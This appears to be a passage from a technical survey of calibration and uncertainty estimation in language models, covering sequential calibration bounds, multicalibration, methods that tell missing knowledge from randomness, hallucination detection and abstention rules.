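In Hart's proof the average error shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), so the total over T days grows like T^(2/3). Nobody improved on that rate for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, lowered the exponent by a small unspecified amount. Their method relies on the forecaster's ability to repair some past errors. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 60%, the forecaster can forecast 60% again on a day when rain is less likely than that, which cancels part of the surplus. They reduced the problem to a game on a row of cells. One player places plus and minus signs in the cells to record such surpluses and deficits, and an opponent tries to make as many signs as possible survive.

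*Efficient Sequential Calibration* (Zhang, 2026) turned the existence proof for this game into an algorithm, but its running time grows like T^3.5, or about 10²¹ steps for a million forecasts. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.66294. Dagan and colleagues proved that an adversary can always force total error to grow at least like T^0.54389. The last column below leaves out constant factors, so it shows only relative growth rates.

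| Bound | Growth of total error | For a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable (Foster and Vohra) | T^0.66667 | 10,000 |
| Achievable (Dai and Fishelson) | T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Unavoidable (Dagan and colleagues) | T^0.54389 | 1,800 |
| Unavoidable, from fair coin tosses | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

### Treating nearby forecasts alike

The usual measure of calibration error treats 49.9% and 50% as unrelated forecasts, which accounts for much of the error in the table of wet and dry days. By day 100, the lower of the two alternating forecasts has risen to 49.5%. A user would see a forecaster who says roughly 50% every day in a place where it rains every other day. Yet after 1,000 days the standard total error is about 500, nearly the largest possible for forecasts of one half.

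Smooth calibration error removes this oddity. If pₜ is the forecast on day t and xₜ the outcome, it is the largest possible value of

Σ f(pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ),

where the weight f(p) lies between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than p does. Nearby forecasts receive nearly equal weights, so a surplus at 49.9% cancels a deficit at 50%. On the same 1,000 days, this error is below 3.

Under this measure the forecaster no longer needs randomness. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a deterministic method from 2025 that works on every sequence. Its T forecasts can be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by a total of at most 2√T + 1. For a million forecasts that is at most 2,001, an average of 0.2 percentage points each. Oakes's impossibility result therefore depends on differences between forecasts that no user would notice.

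Ji and Gu, who developed some of the proof ideas with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, showed that no forecaster can make the expected smooth error grow more slowly than √T over T forecasts. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove this, because a forecaster can cancel past errors by leaning slightly to one side of 50%. Their proof instead uses an adversary that sets the chance of rain according to the surplus, which is the number of rainy days minus the sum of the forecasts. Rain is more likely than not when the surplus is positive and less likely when it is negative. To bring a positive surplus down, the forecaster has to forecast above a chance of rain that is already above one half. High forecasts therefore turn out too high and, by the same reasoning, low ones too low, which increases the smooth error. If the forecaster lets the surplus grow instead, the adversary makes it rain every day once the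 surplus reaches √T/3, so the surplus can never shrink. A large deficit leads to permanent dry weather in the same way. Over a million forecasts, the expected smooth error is at least 58.

### Guarantees from independent samples

Developers usually assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. This rules out an adversary, but the learner may have no information about the source beyond the sample.

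Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) worked out when a learner can guarantee calibration for every possible source. It can do so, for example, by sorting the inputs into a limited number of bins and giving each bin the frequency observed in it. With 10,000 held-back examples in ten equal bins, each frequency rests on 1,000 examples and has a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 bins, each frequency rests on ten examples and has a typical error of up to 16 points. A method that assigns a continuous range of probabilities, such as one that smoothly rescales a network's scores, cannot have such a guarantee, however much data it uses. Smooth rescaling can work well in practice, but only because real sources are less difficult than the worst possible one.

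Getting the probability right for each individual input is harder still. Suppose a model must estimate each student's chance of passing an exam, no two students are alike, and no student appears more than once in the data. The data would look alike whether every student had a 50% chance or each result was already settled, with half the students passing. A model that predicts 50% for every student is calibrated in both cases. But in the second case, a new student's true probability is either 0% or 100%, and no method can determine from the data which case applies.

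Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) examined a compromise for methods that return a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Suppose the set must contain the right answer 90% of the time within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is chosen. A method's misses might all fall within one group of the smallest allowed size, so to be safe it can miss only 10% of that group, or 1% of all cases. The guarantee is therefore no easier to meet than an ordinary one set at 99%, and the sets may have to be very large.

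### Calibration within chosen groups

Average calibration is too weak for many uses. Heiss and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on average are often overconfident on inputs far from their training data and underconfident on familiar ones. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and co-authors proposed an intermediate standard called multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of several groups that the user chooses in advance. These groups may overlap.

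Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a simple way to calibrate predictions within groups. The procedure finds a group and a score for which the predictions are off on average, replaces that score with the observed frequency, and repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of cases it affects times the square of the gap between the score and the observed frequency. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

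One of their examples has three equally likely inputs. At first the user names two groups, one containing inputs 1 and 3 and the other containing input 2.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Initial prediction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.497 |
| After correction with the two groups | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.227 |
| After adding a group for input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.013 |

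With the original groups, the procedure corrects input 2 and then stops. The prediction for input 1 is still far too low, but averaging it with input 3 offsets enough of the error to keep the group within the permitted tolerance. A separate group for input 1 reveals the error. If every input had its own group, perfect multicalibration would require predicting the true probability for each one, which brings back the problem of the students who each appear only once. The choice of groups therefore determines how closely the guarantee applies to individual inputs, and each added group needs enough examples of its own.

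Fedorova and colleagues used the method to predict whether each answer from Qwen3-8B was correct. Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model from Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before answering. Earlier work had formed groups by question topic. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the written reasoning, which another language model sorted by features such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

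Answers about computer security show why topics alone were not enough. After calibration by topic, the answers with scores between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, accuracy was only 50.0%, and for the remaining 53 answers it was 90.6%. The average confidence was about 76% in both cases. The numbers of answers are small, but the results on four whole benchmarks point the same way. The table gives Brier scores on questions that the researchers held back:

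| Calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| On average only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Always predicting 50%, which requires no information, gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the original scores did worse than this on three of the four benchmarks. Most of the improvement comes from ordinary calibration, which replaces the scores in each range with the accuracy observed there. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by a further 4.5–15.0%. Calibrating by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, although the procedure did not use the topics. The model's errors seem to depend partly on how it reasoned and not only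 on the subject.

The method needs labelled answers to questions like those users will ask. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor calibrated on trivia may fail on politics. Multicalibration corrects a separate estimate of whether an answer is right. It leaves the language model unchanged, and a developer still has to decide what to show the user.

### The calibration of base models and assistants

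Base models become largely calibrated as a side effect of training to reduce log loss, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. Błasiok and co-authors (2023) proved that a predictor's smooth calibration error is small if and only if no gentle adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss by much. A large network can usually learn such an adjustment during training, so a well-trained one should have little left to gain from it. Kalai and Vempala cite this work in support of their assumption, but caution that it deals with a different architecture and notion of calibration.

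Because the same answer can be worded in many ways, Nakkiran and co-authors (2025) measured calibration over meanings. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven samples out of ten mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. Base models were well calibrated in this sense on a range of question-answering tasks. Yona and colleagues simulated data to match one of the published calibration curves. Their simulated model is wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence stays close to its accuracy throughout.

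Nakkiran and co-authors explain the result with the same argument about log loss. A model can adjust its probabilities over meanings only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. They expected calibration to fail when the model has to reason its way to an answer, because it can't predict where the reasoning will lead, and their experiments confirmed this. Calibration also failed after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning.

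OpenAI's 2023 technical report gives an average gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-4's multiple-choice answers of 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 points after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala consider this increase consistent with their theorem because the reinforcement learning also reduced hallucination.

Rewarding correct answers is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each is right as often as the model gives it. As with the bent coin, always giving the more likely answer is right more often (60% of the time) than sampling (52%). Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards always giving that answer. Accuracy goes up, but repeated sampling now suggests 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

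Developers can change the reward to counteract this. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and co-authors, has the model state its confidence and subtracts from the reward the squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence loses 0.40 points on average, while one that states 60% loses 0.24, the lowest possible average. The paper reports much better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

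## Whether a model can tell missing knowledge from randomness

A calibrated model spreads its probability over many answers both when it lacks a fact and when many answers are acceptable. If a user asks for a stranger's birthday, the model might give each of 365 dates the same probability. If the user asks for a cat name, it might spread its probability just as thinly over 365 names, any of which would be acceptable, whereas only one of the dates is correct. A system that declined to answer whenever the probability was spread out would not suggest a cat name, and one that ignored the spread would make up a birthday. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty may depend on the setting, but a system has to distinguish these two requests to handle both well.

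### One answer per question

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a bone will need a cast. The scans that receive this prediction may all be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each one. Or half of them may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't distinguish them. If each scan appears only once, with one decision, the data look the same in both cases, and the 50% prediction is calibrated in both.

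The training loss can't distinguish the two cases, because it settles at 1 bit per scan in both. A better model could reduce the loss to zero on clear-cut scans, but no model could lower it on ambiguous ones. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that developers generally don't know the entropy of the true answers, so they can't tell from the loss how much a model still has to learn.

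One approach is to train the model to report its own ignorance. For a coin, it would output a distribution over the possible chances of heads, which should be wide after a few tosses and narrow after many. Several methods try to teach this from single outcomes by averaging an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that training this way doesn't make the model report its ignorance accurately.

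Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten, and the loss is the squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome. A learner that claims to be certain that the chance of heads is 0.7 has an average loss of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A less certain learner, which puts half its belief on 0.5 and half on 0.9, also predicts 0.7 on average, but its average loss is 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the variance of its reported distribution, so the loss penalises any reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues showed that for every convex loss, including log loss, the learner minimises its loss by reporting complete certainty, even after a single toss.

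A common remedy adds a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. Bengs and colleagues proved that if λ is too small, the learner still always claims certainty, and if it is too large, some doubt remains even with unlimited data. Their proofs don't rule out every value in between. In simulations with a fair coin, they measured the width of the reported distribution on a scale from 0 bits (complete certainty) to about 10 bits (complete ignorance):

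| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With λ = 10, the learner needs 100,000 tosses to become as certain as it is after 1,000 tosses with λ = 0.1, so the reported ignorance depends heavily on a constant the developer picks. According to Bengs and colleagues, the problem arises because one outcome can't show how much doubt was appropriate, which depends on how much the learner had already seen.

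A different weakness of ensembles is that they can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when their networks make similar errors. In a toy problem from Johnson and colleagues, the true probabilities varied too finely for the networks to fit. With plenty of data, the networks converged on similar wrong probabilities, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low.

### Two answers per question

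A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan separates the two cases.

| Decisions of the two doctors | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly need a cast, half clearly don't |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| Both say "no cast" | 25% | 50% |
| They disagree | 50% | 0% |

Pairs of answers also reveal intermediate cases. Among inputs that the model can't tell apart,

P(both answers are yes) − P(one answer is yes)² = variance of the true probability of yes.

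If half the coins in a collection land heads with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, two tosses of a randomly chosen coin both land heads with probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. Subtracting 0.5² leaves 0.16, which is the square of 0.4, the difference between each coin's true chance of heads and the prediction of 0.5. For a collection of fair coins, the same subtraction gives zero.

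Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their model learns to predict pairs of answers and is given one answer when it predicts the other. They compare the model to a student who peeks at a classmate's work, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. For the mixed coins, the model gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.82 after one toss lands heads. The variance is then 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, as before. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when both its average prediction and its variance estimate are right for each group of inputs it can't distinguish.

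For written answers, the confidence score C is the probability of an answer divided by its probability after the model has seen that same answer given to the question.

| Question and answer | Probability at first | Probability after seeing it | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next toss of a fair coin: "heads" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A name for a cat, 365 equally common choices | 1/365 | 1/365 | 1 |
| A stranger's birthday, 365 equally likely dates | 1/365 | 1 | 1/365 |

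The score separates the cat from the birthday, although the model's initial probabilities are identical. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the chance that its answer is one the source would never give is at most 1 − C. To see why, let t be the true probability that the source gives a particular answer, which may vary among questions the model can't tell apart. The model's probability for the answer is the average E[t], and its probability of seeing the answer twice is E[t²], so C = E[t]²/E[t²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

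E[t]² ≤ E[t²] × P(t > 0),

and so P(t > 0) is at least C. For the birthday, the bound is exact: 1 − C is 364/365, the chance that the date is wrong.

The bound treats an answer as false only if the source never gives it, so a misconception that the source repeats can receive a high score. The answers in each training pair must also be independent, because if the two doctors confer, an ambiguous scan will look clear-cut. A fact that appears only once in the training text has no second answer, and Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns these facts. In principle, a model could still learn that two answers about a birthday normally agree, using people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and apply this to a person it has never encountered.

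Johnson and colleagues tested each method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to estimate the share of people who chose each label, and they compared each method's predicted error with its actual squared error. They then repeated the test on a harder version with extra categories and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image.

| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
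|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled, but its reported uncertainty stayed the same. The network trained on pairs was nearly right both times.

Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement, for example that the digit is even. They sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. Filtering by C left more usable answers at a lower hallucination rate than filtering by the probability of the statement or by agreement among samples. Some scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers scored about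 10,000 or more. The method therefore works on language in a controlled setting, but even there, it is hard to calibrate a model over pairs of whole sentences.

### Higher-order calibration

Pairs give the average and variance of the true probabilities, but very different situations can share both. For example, the coins with a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of heads have the same average (0.5) and variance (0.16) as a collection in which 32% of coins have two heads, 32% have two tails and 36% are fair. Yet the average entropy of a toss, which is the aleatoric part, is 0.469 bits for the bent coins and 0.36 bits for the other collection. Three tosses per coin don't separate them either, since all three agree 73% of the time in both. Four tosses do, because all four agree for 65.6% of the bent coins and 68.5% of the others.

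Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extend the method to any number k of independent answers per input. Their model predicts a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these scans have a 100% chance of needing a cast and half have a 0% chance". The model is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true probabilities follow that mixture. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over those inputs, and its epistemic estimate equals the true spread of their probabilities. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the source of the data. It doesn't identify which scans are ambiguous, because the model can't distinguish between scans that receive the same mixture.

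With two possible outcomes, k answers per input bring the predicted mixture within about 1/√k of the true one, plus any error in predicting the k answers themselves. Pairs are enough if 4p(1 − p), a simpler measure of randomness, replaces entropy. Data requirements grow quickly with the number of outcomes. To keep the error in predicting the k answers below 0.1 with 95% probability, the following numbers of inputs are enough for each group that receives the same prediction:

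| Possible outcomes | Answers per input | Sufficient inputs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 5 | about 278,000 |

In practice, less data can be enough. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues calibrated an image classifier with half of the 10,000 photographs that Johnson and colleagues had used, sorting them into at most 100 groups. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as they used more labels per photograph, and using more than two clearly helped. The photographs with the most epistemic uncertainty mostly showed ordinary objects that people recognised easily, but from unusual angles or in tight crops. Poor-quality pictures that people disagreed about made up most of those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty.

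The method can't be used where only one answer can ever exist, such as a patient's outcome after an operation. It is also hard to apply to free-form text, because the number of possible answers is enormous. A developer can cheaply collect repeated answers from a larger language model, but those answers reflect the larger model's uncertainty, which may come partly from its own ignorance.

### Predicting where a larger model is certain

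In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model to classify a small model's uncertainty. They looked for tokens on which the small model was unsure. If the larger model was nearly certain, they called the small model's uncertainty epistemic, and otherwise they called it "aleatoric-like". For example, uncertainty about the next word is epistemic after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one continuation, but aleatoric after "Vänern is", which has many.

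They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads only the small model's internal activations, to predict which tokens the larger model would be certain about. For the main test, they used tokens from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, keeping only those on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random token the larger model is certain about above a random token it is not certain about. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

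| Small and large model | Test text | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Wikipedia | 0.94 |
| The same | Computer code | 0.82 |
| The same | European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion parameters | Wikipedia | 0.87 |
| The same | Computer code | 0.67 |

For the LLaMA pair on Wikipedia, the small model's entropy alone gave an AUC of only 0.54, so the probe was using information that the output probabilities didn't show. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia but also worked on other text, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to encyclopaedia writing. However, these tests left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately sure. In a test with 7- and 65-billion-parameter models, including those tokens lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%.

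The study's definition of epistemic uncertainty limits how much the probe can help with hallucination. The probe detects knowledge that a larger model has and a smaller one lacks, so it can't detect facts missing from both models' training data. If neither model has seen a stranger's birthday, for example, both will be unsure of the date, and the study will label that uncertainty aleatoric-like.

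Newer work looks for signals inside a single model. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) studies models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. It builds on a finding from image recognition that disagreement between experts can stand in for disagreement between the models in an ensemble. This would avoid the need to run several models, but experts trained together may make the same mistakes.

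### Repeating the prompt

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model and no extra training. They gave the model a prompt followed by one of its own candidate answers, then a marker for the start of a new document, then the same prompt again. If the model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, it should use the answer as a hint and copy it, whereas if many answers are possible, seeing one should barely change its prediction. The reasoning resembles the pairs method of Johnson and colleagues, but nobody has trained the model to respond this way.

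The method worked as intended in an artificial task. A small model learned to answer questions with fixed answers and questions whose answers changed at random each time, and a marker showed which kind each question was. When a prompt included an answer, the model copied it for the fixed questions, even if the answer was wrong, and ignored it for the random ones.

On real text, the results were weaker. With a small LLaMA model of 7 billion parameters and a large one of 30 billion, the AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the small model's entropy. It fell to 0.61 with models of 30 and 65 billion parameters. On Pythia models it was 0.53–0.54, about the same as guessing. In one comparison, removing the marker between documents lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56.

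Abbasi Yadkori and co-authors developed a related method in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). They asked a model the same question repeatedly, added its earlier answers to the prompt and measured how much its later answers depended on them. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, note that the method's advantage over simpler measures was limited on ordinary questions with one right answer and appeared mainly on questions with several. The method should help most on questions with several right answers because it is designed to discount harmless variation among answers.

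### Semantic entropy and disagreement between models

Kuhn and co-authors introduced a simpler measure, semantic entropy, in 2023, and Farquhar and co-authors used it to detect hallucinations in 2024. Like the calibration test of Nakkiran and co-authors, it groups sampled answers by meaning, then computes the entropy over the groups. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would form three groups, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, which correctly suggests that the model was guessing.

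If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods share this flaw, because they measure whether a model's answers agree rather than whether they are correct. Reinforcement learning can make the flaw worse, because it pushes a model towards always giving its most likely answer.

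Hamidieh and colleagues compare a model's answers with those of other models as well as with one another. (They presented an earlier version of the work as *Uncovering Confident Failures*.) Their measures are:

- "aleatoric" uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's own answers;
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers;
- "epistemic" uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

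If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the formulas give these results:

| Situation | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model answers "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One model always gives one date, and the others always give different dates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every model picks a birthday at random from 365 dates | 0.997 | 0 | 0.997 |
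| Every model always repeats the same popular falsehood | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method was designed for the case in the second row, which semantic entropy would miss. In the third row, the models are completely ignorant, yet the formulas classify all their uncertainty as aleatoric. Cross-model disagreement can therefore help find errors even though it doesn't separate ignorance from randomness. It also can't detect the shared falsehood in the last row.

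Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with five models of 7–9 billion parameters from different developers. They compared drawing two answers from each of the five models with drawing ten answers from one model, so both methods used ten samples. They measured AUC, the chance that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Total uncertainty raised AUC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on translation from German. When Mistral-7B was the model tested, the average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative method.

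The "epistemic" term was most useful where the model seemed most certain. Among the 5% of answers that were most self-consistent, the other models disagreed significantly more with wrong answers than with right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing. Newer models have replaced both.

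Disagreement between models was less reliable on tasks where the models knew different things. A model that knows an obscure fact will disagree with models that don't, so the method gives it a higher uncertainty score even when its answer is correct. Disagreement was also less reliable when many different answers were acceptable, as in summarising news articles.

### Questions with several right answers

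Most tests of these methods use questions with one right answer, and *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why this makes the methods look better than they are. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's. If only one answer is right, this equals −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten answers gives the right one 0.1, so its epistemic uncertainty is 3.3 bits. On such questions, high entropy always means ignorance, and low entropy usually means knowledge if the model is accurate on average, though confident errors remain possible.

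This link does not hold when a question has several right answers. One of their examples asks for an essential component of the "fire triangle", and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that has learned all three answers and gives each about equally often has an entropy of nearly 1.6 bits. So does a model that has narrowed a stranger's birthday down to three dates and assigns them about equal probability.

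No formula that uses only a model's answer probabilities can tell missing knowledge from randomness. Suppose a model assigns probabilities p to K possible answers. If the true distribution is also p, the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero. But at least one answer has a probability of 1/K or less, and if that answer is the only right one, the epistemic uncertainty is at least log₂ K. Any score computed from p alone is the same in both cases.

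Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. If each member is certain of a different answer, the mutual information, which measures disagreement among the members, is at its maximum. But if those answers are in fact equally common, the average of the members' predictions matches the true distribution exactly, even though each member on its own is badly wrong about it.

One study tested existing methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty on two sets of questions with several right answers. It estimated the true distribution of answers from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. The methods performed close to random guessing. This is a serious warning about using them on open-ended questions, but the study's definition of epistemic uncertainty doesn't measure hallucination. For the question "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", the estimated distribution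 is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but by this definition its epistemic uncertainty is infinite because it gives Anna a probability of zero.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes a similar problem with scores that aim only to separate right answers from wrong ones. On questions with several right answers, Gemma-3-12b's correct answers received higher uncertainty scores, which overlapped more with those of its wrong answers. Underspecified questions had the opposite effect, because the model often settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so its scores were lower than for wrong answers. A model that always answers "Tbilisi" when a user asks for the capital of Georgia would look certain, although it doesn't know which Georgia the user means. Asking some models to state their confidence in words worked better on such questions, which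 suggests that they can recognise missing details even when their answers don't vary.

### Detection without labelled errors

All these methods rely on signs of error in a model's behaviour. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any automatic detector could succeed if it had only true statements to learn from. They use the framework of Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with sets of true statements as the candidate languages. The detector can also check whether the language model can produce any given statement. To succeed, it must determine whether the model can produce anything false, and its answer must be correct from some finite time onward.

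They proved that detection is possible exactly when a learner could name the true set, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible for most collections. A learner with a detector could name the set by going through the candidates in order and treating each one as the output of a language model. The examples would eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector would eventually flag any candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones. The first candidate to survive both checks is the true set.

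The opponent's trick with number sequences also works against a detector. Suppose the model can produce every number in the sequence …, −2, 1, 4, 7, …, which is endless in both directions, and the true examples so far are all 4 or higher. Each time the detector reports a hallucination, the opponent can reveal the next lower number. If the detector stops reporting hallucinations, the opponent can stop revealing lower numbers, and the detector will be wrong.

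Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of candidates if the detector eventually sees every possible statement labelled true or false. The detector can simply report no hallucination until it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce. This assumption is demanding, because the detector may have to wait until someone has labelled the exact error that the model makes.

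The theorem is about whether a model ever produces a falsehood, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches most errors on familiar kinds of question. A limited set of labelled statements can help a detector judge unlabelled ones, if true and false statements differ in similar ways in both groups. In a 2023 study cited by Karbasi and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal activations for sentences labelled true or false. The classifier did significantly better than methods based on the model's probabilities.

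## How many correct answers must be given up to avoid errors

No method of detecting what a system doesn't know is perfect, so a system that abstains when unsure will also withhold some correct answers. How many it withholds depends on how heavily errors count and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is between 0 and 1. If a system's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

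p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t and otherwise abstain. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. Without a penalty the threshold is zero, which is why ordinary accuracy tests reward guessing.

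*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives an equivalent version in which an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, so the system should answer only if its best answer has a probability of being correct above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is above the threshold, so it would answer at either 0.88 or 0.96.

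Chow's rule applies equally to randomness and ignorance. With a penalty of 3, a system should not guess the outcome of tossing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, or a birthday that it has a 70% chance of getting right.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, and that later researchers found the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. For example, a system that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer even when each error loses 3 points. At 90% accuracy it would gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per question, but at 60% it loses 0.6.

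### Answering some questions with no errors at all

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how many questions a learner can answer if it must never be wrong. They assumed noise-free data and a true rule among the learner's candidates. The learner keeps every candidate rule that fits all its training examples, and answers a question only if all the remaining rules give the same answer. The true rule is always among the rules it keeps, so every answer must be right.

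No other strategy with this guarantee can answer more questions. If two of the remaining rules disagree about a case, either could be true, so any answer would risk an error.

Let N be the number of candidate rules or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. After m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

For the customs official with 1,000 candidate rules, who wants to be 98% sure of the result, the formula gives these figures:

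| Examples | Guaranteed coverage, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% |

An official who judges every traveller and accepts errors on 20% of them needs only 55 error-free examples. An official who makes no errors and abstains on at most 20% of travellers needs about 3,500, because the first number grows with the logarithm of N and the second in proportion to N. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no error-free method can improve on proportional growth in general. In their worst case, each rule says that a different kind of traveller are the only smugglers, so a search that finds nothing eliminates at most one rule.

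If the list of rules is infinite, the learner may have no guaranteed coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which a straight line separates points on two facing arcs. However many points the learner has seen, some line that fits them all would misclassify the next one, so the learner has to abstain every time. But they also proved that coverage grows with the sample when the data form bell-shaped clusters.

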